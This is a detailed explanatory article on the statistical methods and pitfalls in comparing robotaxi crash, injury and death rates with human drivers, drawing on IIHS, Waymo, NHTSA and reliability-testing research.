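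Counting every crash that led to a tow as serious distorts the comparison between driverless cars and people. By that definition, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for people. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the serious group. Driverless cars' share of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction fell from about twice the human share to about a third of it.

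Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has none. Of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang used to compare injuries, 52% involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with empty cars and 44% of those with occupied ones, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Leaving out the empty cars removed about 42% of the gap in injuries between driverless cars and people. Jang cautions that cars carrying passengers may also travel on different kinds of routes, at different times or at different speeds from empty ones.

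The IIHS data allow a rough correction of Waymo's injury rate for empty cars. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 31 involved empty cars. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people inside. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would have risen from 21 to about 29. With unknown outcomes counted as injuries on the human side too, the ratio of Waymo's injury crash rate to the human rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. Waymo's rate would still be well below the human rate, but its advantage on injury crashes would be about the same as its advantage on crashes in general.

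Whether to make this correction depends on the question. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver wants to know the risk with a person on board. For a city, an injury avoided because the car was empty still counts as a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse this benefit.

The third pitfall is that companies report driverless cars differently. Waymo's reports list the driver as "none," while Cruise's listed a remote operator. From 2021 to 2024, 456 incidents were reported with "none" as the driver, all but one of them Waymo's. Including incidents with remote operators raises the total to 576, of which 121 involve companies other than Waymo. An analyst who compared the two labels to learn whether remote operators make cars safer would mostly be comparing Waymo with Cruise. The federal form also does not distinguish between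 remote operators who steer the car and those who only advise it, so readers cannot always tell whether software was driving.

### The dispute over raw crash rates

Several early researchers compared crash counts without solving these problems. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the first studies drew on fewer than 20 automated-car crashes and reached different conclusions about whether the cars were safer than people. Banerjee and colleagues later compared 42 crashes reported in California with national figures, and concluded in 2018 that automated cars were between 15 and 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile. California made companies report crashes with any amount of damage, so the state and national figures did not cover the same thing.

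Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, reached a less extreme but still unfavourable result from crashes between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives her rates per 100 million miles, which convert to these rates per million:

| Drivers | Crashes per million miles |
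|---|---|
| Average human drivers | 2.2 |
| Ride-hailing drivers | about 14 |
| Waymo | about 10 |
| Cruise | up to 30 |
| Zoox | up to 40 |

Her rate for Waymo is about eight times the one IIHS later calculated, but much closer to the 7.4 that the IIHS data give when minor crashes are included. Her benchmark for human drivers is about half of IIHS's, and both differences make Waymo look worse.

Waymo responds to raw counts by saying that many of the crashes it reports are very slight. On its safety page, it estimates that in 45% of its federally reported crashes, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Such contacts usually leave only a dent or a scratch. The company says nobody can yet reliably estimate how often people have crashes this slight. These crashes explain only part of the gap. Removing 45% of Cummings's Waymo figure would still leave 5.5 crashes per million miles, more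 than twice her human benchmark. The rest could come from other crashes that people would not have reported, and from a human benchmark that is low for city streets.

The figure for ride-hailing drivers also suggests a counting problem. Cummings thought Waymo was at best as safe as these drivers, and asked why they seemed to be several times more dangerous than average. They may well crash more than other people, since they spend their days in busy streets, but a sixfold difference is hard to believe. A simpler explanation would be that their minor crashes are recorded more completely.

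Land Line reports that Cummings herself considered the rates scientifically invalid and turned to the causes of the crashes instead. Her data also end before Waymo did most of its driving. About 40 million of the 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study date from 2024, and Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million by June 2026. Her comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but her explanation of why other cars run into robotaxis still matters for deciding how to count crashes.

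### Should it count when someone else hits the robotaxi?

In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes Cummings examined, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. People usually blame the driver at the back, but Cummings argued that robotaxis often share the blame because they brake hard for things that aren't there, which engineers call phantom braking. NHTSA was investigating Zoox over unexpected braking at the time. Cummings was more worried about driverless trucks, since a sudden stop at motorway speed would do far more damage than one on a city street.

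Cummings noted that rear-end crashes made up about twice as large a share of robotaxis' crashes as of human drivers'. A robotaxi that brakes well can still have a high share, because a car that hardly ever causes a crash will mostly have crashes that other people cause. In the IIHS figures, another car had run into the back of the Waymo in 20% of its driverless crashes, compared with 11% of human drivers' crash involvements, but this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile. If phantom braking were causing large numbers of police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate should have been higher than people's. But the interval for the ratio of the two rates just reaches 1.03, so the true rates could be about the same.

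Jang approached the question without using mileage. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that hits and one that is hit, so among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars hit another car from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. This method assumes that how often a car is hit depends on how much it drives, which would not hold if driverless cars were prone to phantom braking, or braking hard for no reason. Jang found no sign of phantom braking, since the driverless cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when they were hit from behind. That is weak evidence, because a car that brakes this way may still be moving when it is hit.

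Phantom braking may still cause some crashes. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies and judged that the automated car was, or might have been, mainly responsible in seven, although it had run into the other vehicle in only three.

An analyst could count only the crashes that each driver mainly caused. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's driverless cars mainly caused 10 of their 64 crashes, five of them only possibly, which is 0.20 per million miles. The police data they used do not assign blame in the same way, but an analyst can make a rough estimate for human drivers by assuming that one driver is mainly responsible for each crash. People then caused all of their single-vehicle crashes, and their involvements in other crashes can be divided by the number of vehicles in each crash. That leaves a little over half of the human total,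 or about 2.2 per million miles, so Waymo's rate is about 0.09 times the human rate.

Counting by fault would make Waymo look better. Even if Waymo were to blame for all 13 crashes in which another car ran into the back of it, the ratio would be only about 0.21. Counting every crash is more cautious and avoids relying on the company's own account of who was responsible. It also suits the public-health argument, because the injuries are just as bad whoever caused them. Fault is more useful for deciding who should pay, or for finding out whether the software keeps making a particular mistake.

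### What the federal rules now leave out

Under the reporting rules NHTSA changed in June 2025, whether a company must report a minor crash depends partly on which vehicle hit the other. Companies must still report a crash, whatever the damage, if someone is killed or sent to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For less serious crashes, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has to report damage of $1,000 or less only if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. For example, it no longer has to report a small dent caused by another car hitting a stationary robotaxi.

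This brings the reports closer to what people tell the police, but it makes comparisons over time harder. A company's count could fall in the summer of 2025 without any change in how its cars drive. The share of crashes in which its cars hit something could rise at the same time, only because minor crashes in which something hit its cars had disappeared from the data.

The order still does not require companies to report mileage. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, keep a single up-to-date record of each crash, and use standard codes for damage so that researchers would not have to guess what "minor damage" meant. In May, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. The agency described it as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that collecting mileage would change the order's purpose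 and add to companies' work.

That is a reasonable description of the order's purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between watching for faults and comparing systems. But the United States has no other national record of robotaxi crashes. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year from companies running highly automated vehicles. That is more than three times the number Teoh and colleagues started with, which covered three and a half years. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give researchers another chance to ask for the mileage.

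## Matching the miles, roads and conditions

An analyst who counts crashes by the same rule for people and software can still get the comparison wrong by dividing them by miles driven in different conditions. A mile through busy junctions at midnight is more dangerous than a mile on a quiet road at noon, whoever is driving. If people and software drive different mixtures of miles, their crash rates will differ even if they drive equally well. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something that affects the crash rate, such as the type of road, also differs between the groups.

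### How a pooled rate can mislead

Confounding can make software look safer than people when it is less safe. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and the software crashes 20% more often than people on both.

| | Crash rate on city streets | Crash rate on freeways | Share of miles on freeways | Crash rate on all roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.50 |
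| Software | 4.8 | 1.2 | 90% | 1.56 |

The software's overall rate is 38% lower than people's, only because it does most of its driving on the safer roads.

The usual remedy is standardisation. The analyst works out how many crashes people would have had on the software's miles, and compares that with the number the software had. This means multiplying the software's mileage on each kind of road (m) by the human accident rate there (h), then adding up the results:

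expected crashes = m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + …

In the example, people driving the software's mix of roads would have had 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. The software's rate of 1.56 is 20% higher, which is the correct difference.

The same calculation is a useful check on the IIHS study, because Teoh and colleagues pooled four cities for their main result. San Francisco accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles but 12% of the miles people drove, while Los Angeles accounted for 10% of Waymo's miles and 41% of people's.

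| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50.0 | | 192 | 64 |

Human drivers covering Waymo's miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, close to the published 68%, which pools the cities. The two figures are close partly by chance. Waymo did a larger share of its driving than people did in both Phoenix, which has the highest human crash rate, and San Francisco, which has the lowest, and the two differences roughly cancel. Matching by year as well as city raises the expected number of crashes to about 206 and the reduction to 69%, but this estimate depends on official mileage figures for Phoenix and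 San Francisco that changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

If Waymo had operated only in San Francisco, comparing it with the pooled human crash rate for four cities would have greatly overstated its advantage. Its crash rate there was 62% below the pooled human rate but only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco.

Even the local comparison may be unfair to Waymo. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that California does not require police reports of crashes without injuries to go into the state database. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco figures. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 against California's $1,000, probably explains some of the difference. When Teoh and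 colleagues compared only injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 76% below that of human drivers.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's own researchers match the miles more closely. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the 56.7-million-mile result that the medical open letter cites. The researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, then keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars did not carry passengers at the time.

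The researchers then raise the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. If police record 68 of every 100, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). The researchers make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which is cautious because police miss some of those too.

The last step adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Yin-Hsiu Chen and colleagues at Waymo developed a method that divides the map into small cells and calculates a human crash rate for each. As in the earlier standardisation by city, they then average these rates, weighting each cell by its share of Waymo's miles. A downtown cell with 5% of Waymo's driving therefore gets 5% of the weight in the benchmark, even if it has only 1% of people's driving.

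The human and robotaxi rates also need the same unit, so the human rate should count crashed vehicles, as the IIHS study does, instead of crashes. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to people, as they are.

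Scanlon and colleagues find this mismatch in several earlier studies, including Missy Cummings's. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so her benchmark of 2.2 crashes per million miles equals about 3.9 crashed vehicles per million miles, close to the 4.06 that IIHS calculated. This probably explains most of the difference between the two human benchmarks.

Many of these practices appear in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, written by researchers from universities, insurers and driverless-car developers. It recommends matching driving conditions as closely as the data allow and being careful about applying results from minor crashes to serious ones. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 miles per crash to 500,000 halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only 25%, although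 both add 250,000 miles. Employees of Waymo and IIHS helped write the checklist, so a study that follows it uses a broadly accepted method, but outsiders still need to check the numbers.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes crash rates for its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, along with how much lower they are than its human benchmark. The counts below follow from these figures.

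| Most serious outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The categories overlap, since a fatal crash is also an injury crash. The intervals are calculated from the counts and allow for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, but they treat the human rates as exact. With this many miles, an error in those rates could easily affect the comparison more than chance does.

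The results for injury crashes in each city show how much depends on the benchmark.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
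| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |

Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Most of the difference between the 65% reduction in Los Angeles and the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human benchmark.

Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type. These are the main groups:

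| Type of injury crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single-vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Sideswipes and similar | 12 | 68 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
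| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Junctions account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. The 56.7-million-mile study had already found a 96% reduction at junctions, with a wider interval of 87–99%. It found no type of crash that was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. The larger record also gives a clear result for cyclists, whereas the IIHS study had too few crashes to give one. Front-to-rear crashes have the smallest reduction and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so they offer the most room for improvement.

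### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. The under-reporting correction accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. The remaining gap is unusual compared with the differences between the two organisations' figures in other cities.

| City | IIHS benchmark | IIHS benchmark × 1.47 | Waymo's benchmark | Remaining factor |
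|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 3.6 |

The correction explains the whole difference between the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco something else must raise Waymo's benchmark, or lower the IIHS one, by a factor of 3.6.

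Geography is the most likely explanation. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco at the time of that study. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Dense city streets have more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists per mile than suburban roads, and Waymo's reweighting gives the most weight to the streets its cars use most.

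IIHS may also have missed some crashes. California's records often lack coordinates, so the researchers had to match crashes to the urban area by city name. Where the road type was missing, they used the road's name to decide whether it was a freeway. This is difficult in San Francisco, where US Route 101 is a freeway in some places and an ordinary street in others. IIHS also included trucks and motorcycles, but this matters much less. Scanlon and colleagues put the effect at about 5% in national data.

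Waymo's benchmark may also be too high. If San Francisco's streets were more than three times as dangerous as Phoenix's, we might expect Waymo's own injury rate to be much higher there too, but it is only about 20% higher. The human rate of airbag deployments, which needs no correction for under-reporting, is about 1.5 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, compared with 3.4 times for injuries.

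Neither pattern proves that the benchmark is wrong. Cars can injure pedestrians and cyclists at low speed without setting off an airbag, and software that is especially good at junctions would have its largest advantage in a city with many junctions. Under-reporting in San Francisco could also differ from the national average. Scanlon and colleagues cite a local study that found no police reports for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists who appeared in hospital records.

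If the true benchmark for San Francisco were the IIHS figure with the same under-reporting correction, 1.87, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 90% to 64% there and from 82% to 71% across all five cities. This benchmark is probably too strict, because it compares Waymo's city driving with people's driving across the whole bay area. Waymo would still have a lower injury crash rate than people, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco is much less certain than an interval of 87–93% suggests. Waymo publishes the human crash counts and the mileage for both Waymo and human drivers in each map cell, so outside researchers can investigate the gap.

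### Conditions that are harder to match

Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust its current benchmark for this because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage. But the percentages could also mean that the software drives less well in the dark. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate mileage for day and night.

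Speed is another possible confounder. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. A fleet that keeps to slow streets will have fewer deadly crashes than one that also uses fast main roads. Reweighting by map cell removes some of this difference, but a fast road and a slow one can run through the same cell.

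None of the five cities has much snow, so the comparison is fair in that respect but shows little about how Waymo would do in a Minneapolis winter. A company that parked its cars during storms would have easier miles than human drivers in the same city, and annual mileage figures would not show the difference.

Measuring crashes per mile favours robotaxis somewhat, because it includes the miles they drive empty between passengers. Suppose 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, a figure invented for the example. Its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.12 per million miles with a passenger on board. That would still be 70% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% when all miles are counted.

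Whether robotaxis increase injury crashes overall depends on how many miles they drive for each mile of human driving they replace. At 18% of the human injury rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile replaced before injury crashes increased. That is unlikely when a robotaxi replaces a taxi, but a ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk may replace no human driving, and then every robotaxi mile adds some risk. Waymo therefore uses the wrong threshold when it argues on its safety page that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%.

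### Freeways need their own benchmark

Freeways have barriers between opposing traffic, few pedestrians and no junctions. In 2023, US freeways had 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles, and other roads had 1.60. Comparing software with the average for all roads would therefore make its freeway driving look too safe and its city driving look too dangerous.

Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven too little on them. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, have prepared human benchmarks for when it has driven more, using 2023 police and mileage data for five urban areas. Depending on the area, human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

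Location also matters on freeways. Drivers in Atlanta were in about 14 fatal crashes per billion freeway miles, compared with five in Phoenix. A driverless fleet in Phoenix with a rate of 14 would look as safe as people if an analyst compared it with Atlanta drivers, even though its fatal crash rate was nearly three times that of local drivers.

Minor freeway crashes are also a poor guide to fatal ones. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of the freeway crashes that police record but less than a quarter of the fatal ones. Pedestrians are involved in 1% or less of all recorded freeway crashes but in 9–21% of fatal ones. Human drivers rarely hit pedestrians on freeways, so even if a fleet drove tens of millions of freeway miles without hitting one, that would show little about how its cars would react to a pedestrian.

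### Companies that publish no mileage

All of these adjustments require mileage data, so analysts can make them only for Waymo. A company with a bad safety record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published results may come from the safest part of the industry.

California regulators published some early mileage figures. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used them to calculate crash rates in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported about one million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. They found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. But their human benchmark came from ride-hailing companies' reports. Scanlon and colleagues point out that these reports had no standard rule for which crashes to include and did not state how serious the crashes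 were. The two rates may therefore count different kinds of crashes, which would make them hard to compare even when the mileage is known.

When a company's mileage is unknown, an analyst can still calculate how far its cars would have had to drive to match the human crash rate. IIHS counted 32 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco up to the end of 2023. At the human rate of 2.40 per million miles, people would have had that many crashes in about 13 million miles. Cruise's cars had a lower crash rate than people only if they had driven further than that in the city.

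In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding published a matched case-control study, which compares accidents that happened in similar conditions instead of using mileage. It compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to have accidents in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

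These results are weak evidence about today's robotaxis because the study included supervised Level 2 cars. Without mileage data, it is also hard to tell whether the vehicles handled dusk badly or did more of their driving then.

Jang's more recent study of driverless cars suggests the opposite about turning, although Jang cautions that the two studies' results on turning are not directly comparable. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. Both findings fit Waymo's large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes.

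The turning result depends on how well a language model classified the crash descriptions. Jang tested this by instead using the coded vehicle movements to count every crash that could have involved such a turn. With the human crashes weighted to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate, this upper limit was 1.24 times the human share, so the coded data alone do not rule out a problem with turning.

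Jang's method also provides a little evidence about Waymo's competitors. Excluding Waymo's cars, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, compared with 12 when Waymo is included. The interval for the other companies is 0 to 45, well below the human figure of 100. This suggests their cars are also good at not hitting the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't measure how often they crash.

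## How much operating experience a comparison needs

Even when an analyst matches every mile correctly, a comparison based on only a few accidents can mislead. Teoh and colleagues found two police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymos in Austin, where the cars had driven only about 560,000 miles. That is 3.6 crashes per million miles, slightly worse than the local human rate of 3.48, although Waymo did much better than people in the study as a whole. Carscoops put this contrast in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). One fewer crash would have cut Waymo's Austin rate to 1.8, about half the human rate.

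### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe rare accidents with the Poisson distribution. If accidents happen at a rate of λ per mile and a fleet drives n miles, the expected number is m = λn, and the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

A fleet that crashed at the human rate would average 1.9 crashes over Waymo's Austin mileage. It would have a 14% chance of no crashes, a 28% chance of one, a 27% chance of two and a 31% chance of three or more. Two crashes is therefore about what human drivers would have had, but a much safer fleet could easily have had two as well.

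The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's early crash rate in Austin, based on two crashes, runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. At the lower limit, a fleet driving the same distance would have a 2.5% chance of two or more crashes, and at the upper limit it would have a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate there to nearly four times as high. Waymo later had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 21.1 million miles in the city, which suggests that the early figure was mostly bad luck.

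The model assumes that the accident rate stays constant, that one accident does not make another more likely, and that the records include every accident. Real fleets violate all three assumptions to some extent. Software updates change the rate, and one fault can affect many cars at once. A single crash can also kill several people, so the model fits fatal crashes better than deaths.

Software failures can be described with probabilities, even though a program that fails on a particular input will usually fail on it every time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Littlewood, a software-reliability researcher at City University in London, explains that the uncertainty comes from the program's inputs, because nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive.

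### How many miles without a death

Kalra, who argued that driverless cars need not be perfect, also calculated with Paddock in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. Their calculation used the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the 2025 figure.

The simplest case is a fleet that has not killed anyone. Under the Poisson model, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). The further it goes without one, the harder it is to believe that its true rate is as high as the human rate. By convention, analysts reject that possibility when a fleet with the human rate would have no more than a 5% chance of doing so well. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

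n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

If human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death, a distance over which human driving would cause about three.

If the fleet has had one death, the analyst instead needs the distance over which a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. To find it, the analyst solves e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05 for m, the number of deaths expected over that distance at the human rate. Each further death adds another term inside the brackets and increases the distance needed.

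| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

The 5% limit is a choice. Lowering it to 1%, which means 99% confidence, would require the fleet to drive 422 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but half of all fleets exactly as dangerous as people would pass.

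When Kalra and Paddock did these calculations, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that before driverless cars were sold to the public, nobody could prove by test driving alone that the cars killed fewer people than human drivers did.

Waymo has now driven nearly that far. Its total rose from about 221 million miles at the end of March 2026, the sum of Waymo's figures for each city, to 271.3 million at the end of June. In those three months, its cars drove more miles than the imaginary fleet would have driven in two years. But Waymo drove these miles while running a public service, so the conclusion about proof before release still holds.

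Waymo has not shown that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, but Slotkin counts two deaths in crashes involving its driverless cars. If that count is complete, the rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate of 1.10 is well inside this range. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which the company describes as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving.

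The national rate is a slightly unfair benchmark because it includes freeways, where deaths are rarer per mile. At the 2023 rate for other roads, 1.60, people would cause about 4.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with two deaths would need 393 million miles to pass at that rate, and 578 million against the 1.09 benchmark. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take about a year and a half to reach 578 million miles, and it would have to get there without another death. These calculations count every death, including the two for which Slotkin says Waymo's cars were not at fault.

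### Why a small advantage takes billions of miles

The test without deaths requires the shortest distance. Any real fleet that drives far enough will have some deaths, and the analyst then has to separate a real advantage from luck. The gap between two accident counts grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the random variation in them grows only with the square root of that distance, so a small difference in accident rates takes a very long time to detect.

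Suppose the software really causes 20% fewer deaths than people. Over 100 million miles, people would be expected to cause 1.09 deaths and the software 0.87, a difference too small to detect. Over 5 billion miles, the expected numbers are 54 and 43, and a test at 95% confidence has about an even chance of showing that the software is safer. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars.

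The requirement depends heavily on how much safer the software is.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed for at least an 80% chance of showing that the software is safer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 580 million |
| 90% | 435 million |

The first two rows come from Kalra and Paddock, who use an approximation that works only when there are many deaths to count. The other three rows therefore use the exact Poisson probabilities.

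These numbers affect how much Kalra and Slotkin disagree in practice. A 5% reduction in deaths would satisfy Kalra, but no company could prove it with a fleet of realistic size. Slotkin's case depends on a very large reduction, which is much easier to prove. Convincing evidence could take only a few years to collect if Waymo's cars prevent 80% or 90% of deaths, but decades if they prevent 20%.

Regulators could instead use a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. Developers would have to show only that the software is not much worse than people. If the software is truly 20% safer, and regulators would accept proof that it is no more than 20% worse, the difference the test has to detect doubles and the required mileage falls by three-quarters, to about 2.8 billion miles. But software could pass this test and still cause more deaths than people do.

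The choice also depends on which mistake would do more harm. Approving software that is more dangerous than people leads to more deaths, but so does rejecting software that is safer, because people go on driving in its place. A test at 95% confidence limits the chance of the first mistake to 5%, but the chance of the second depends on the mileage. After 5 billion miles, software that is 20% safer than people still has a 50% chance of failing the test. Treating software as dangerous because it hasn't been shown to be safer would therefore mean rejecting a lot of good software.

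The table understates the difficulty of the comparison because it treats the human rate as exactly known. The rate is an estimate from one year's records, and it can change a lot over the decades such a comparison might take. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Aviation's target of a billion hours

Airliner flight-control software may have to meet a much stricter standard. Littlewood gives the example of software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in each hour of flight. At 25 mph, American drivers' death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, so the aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter per hour.

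By the same rule of three, software must run for 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure before we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10ˣ hours (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy.

Running more copies of the software at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. The world's airlines made about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025. If each flight lasted two and a half hours and every aircraft ran the same software, the airlines would need about 32 years without a failure.

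Showing that software matches today's human crews would take less flying, since their record is one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. The software would have to complete about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, which would take a trial with 100 aircraft making four flights a day each about 115 years.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly prove such figures. In their example, a system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take about 114 years to produce one. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

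Butler and Finelli then looked at whether engineers could save time by learning from the faults they fix. When a program fails in testing, engineers correct it and test it again, and the gaps between failures should get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extends it to predict how reliable the program will become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth.

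Such rapid progress does not last. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

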